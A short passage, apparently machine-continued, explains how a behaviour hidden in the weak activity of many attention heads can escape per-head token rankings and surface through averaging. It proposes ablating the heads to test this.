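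Luger and colleagues describe another possible form of superposition, in which a behaviour is hidden in the weak activity of many heads that each seem to do something else when strongly active. Token rankings would be especially likely to miss it. For example, if 20 heads all gave "not" a lift of 1.5, and each gave a different set of tokens lifts of 5, "not" could be missing from all 20 top-ten lists. If each of those other tokens had a lift of 1 in the remaining 19 heads, its average would be only 1.2, so averaging across the heads would put "not" first.

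That average would only be suggestive, because pooled scores also reflect whatever is prominent in the text. A researcher could test it by ablating the 20 heads on sentences containing "not", first one at a time and then all together, and comparing the drop in performance with that from ablating 20 other heads.
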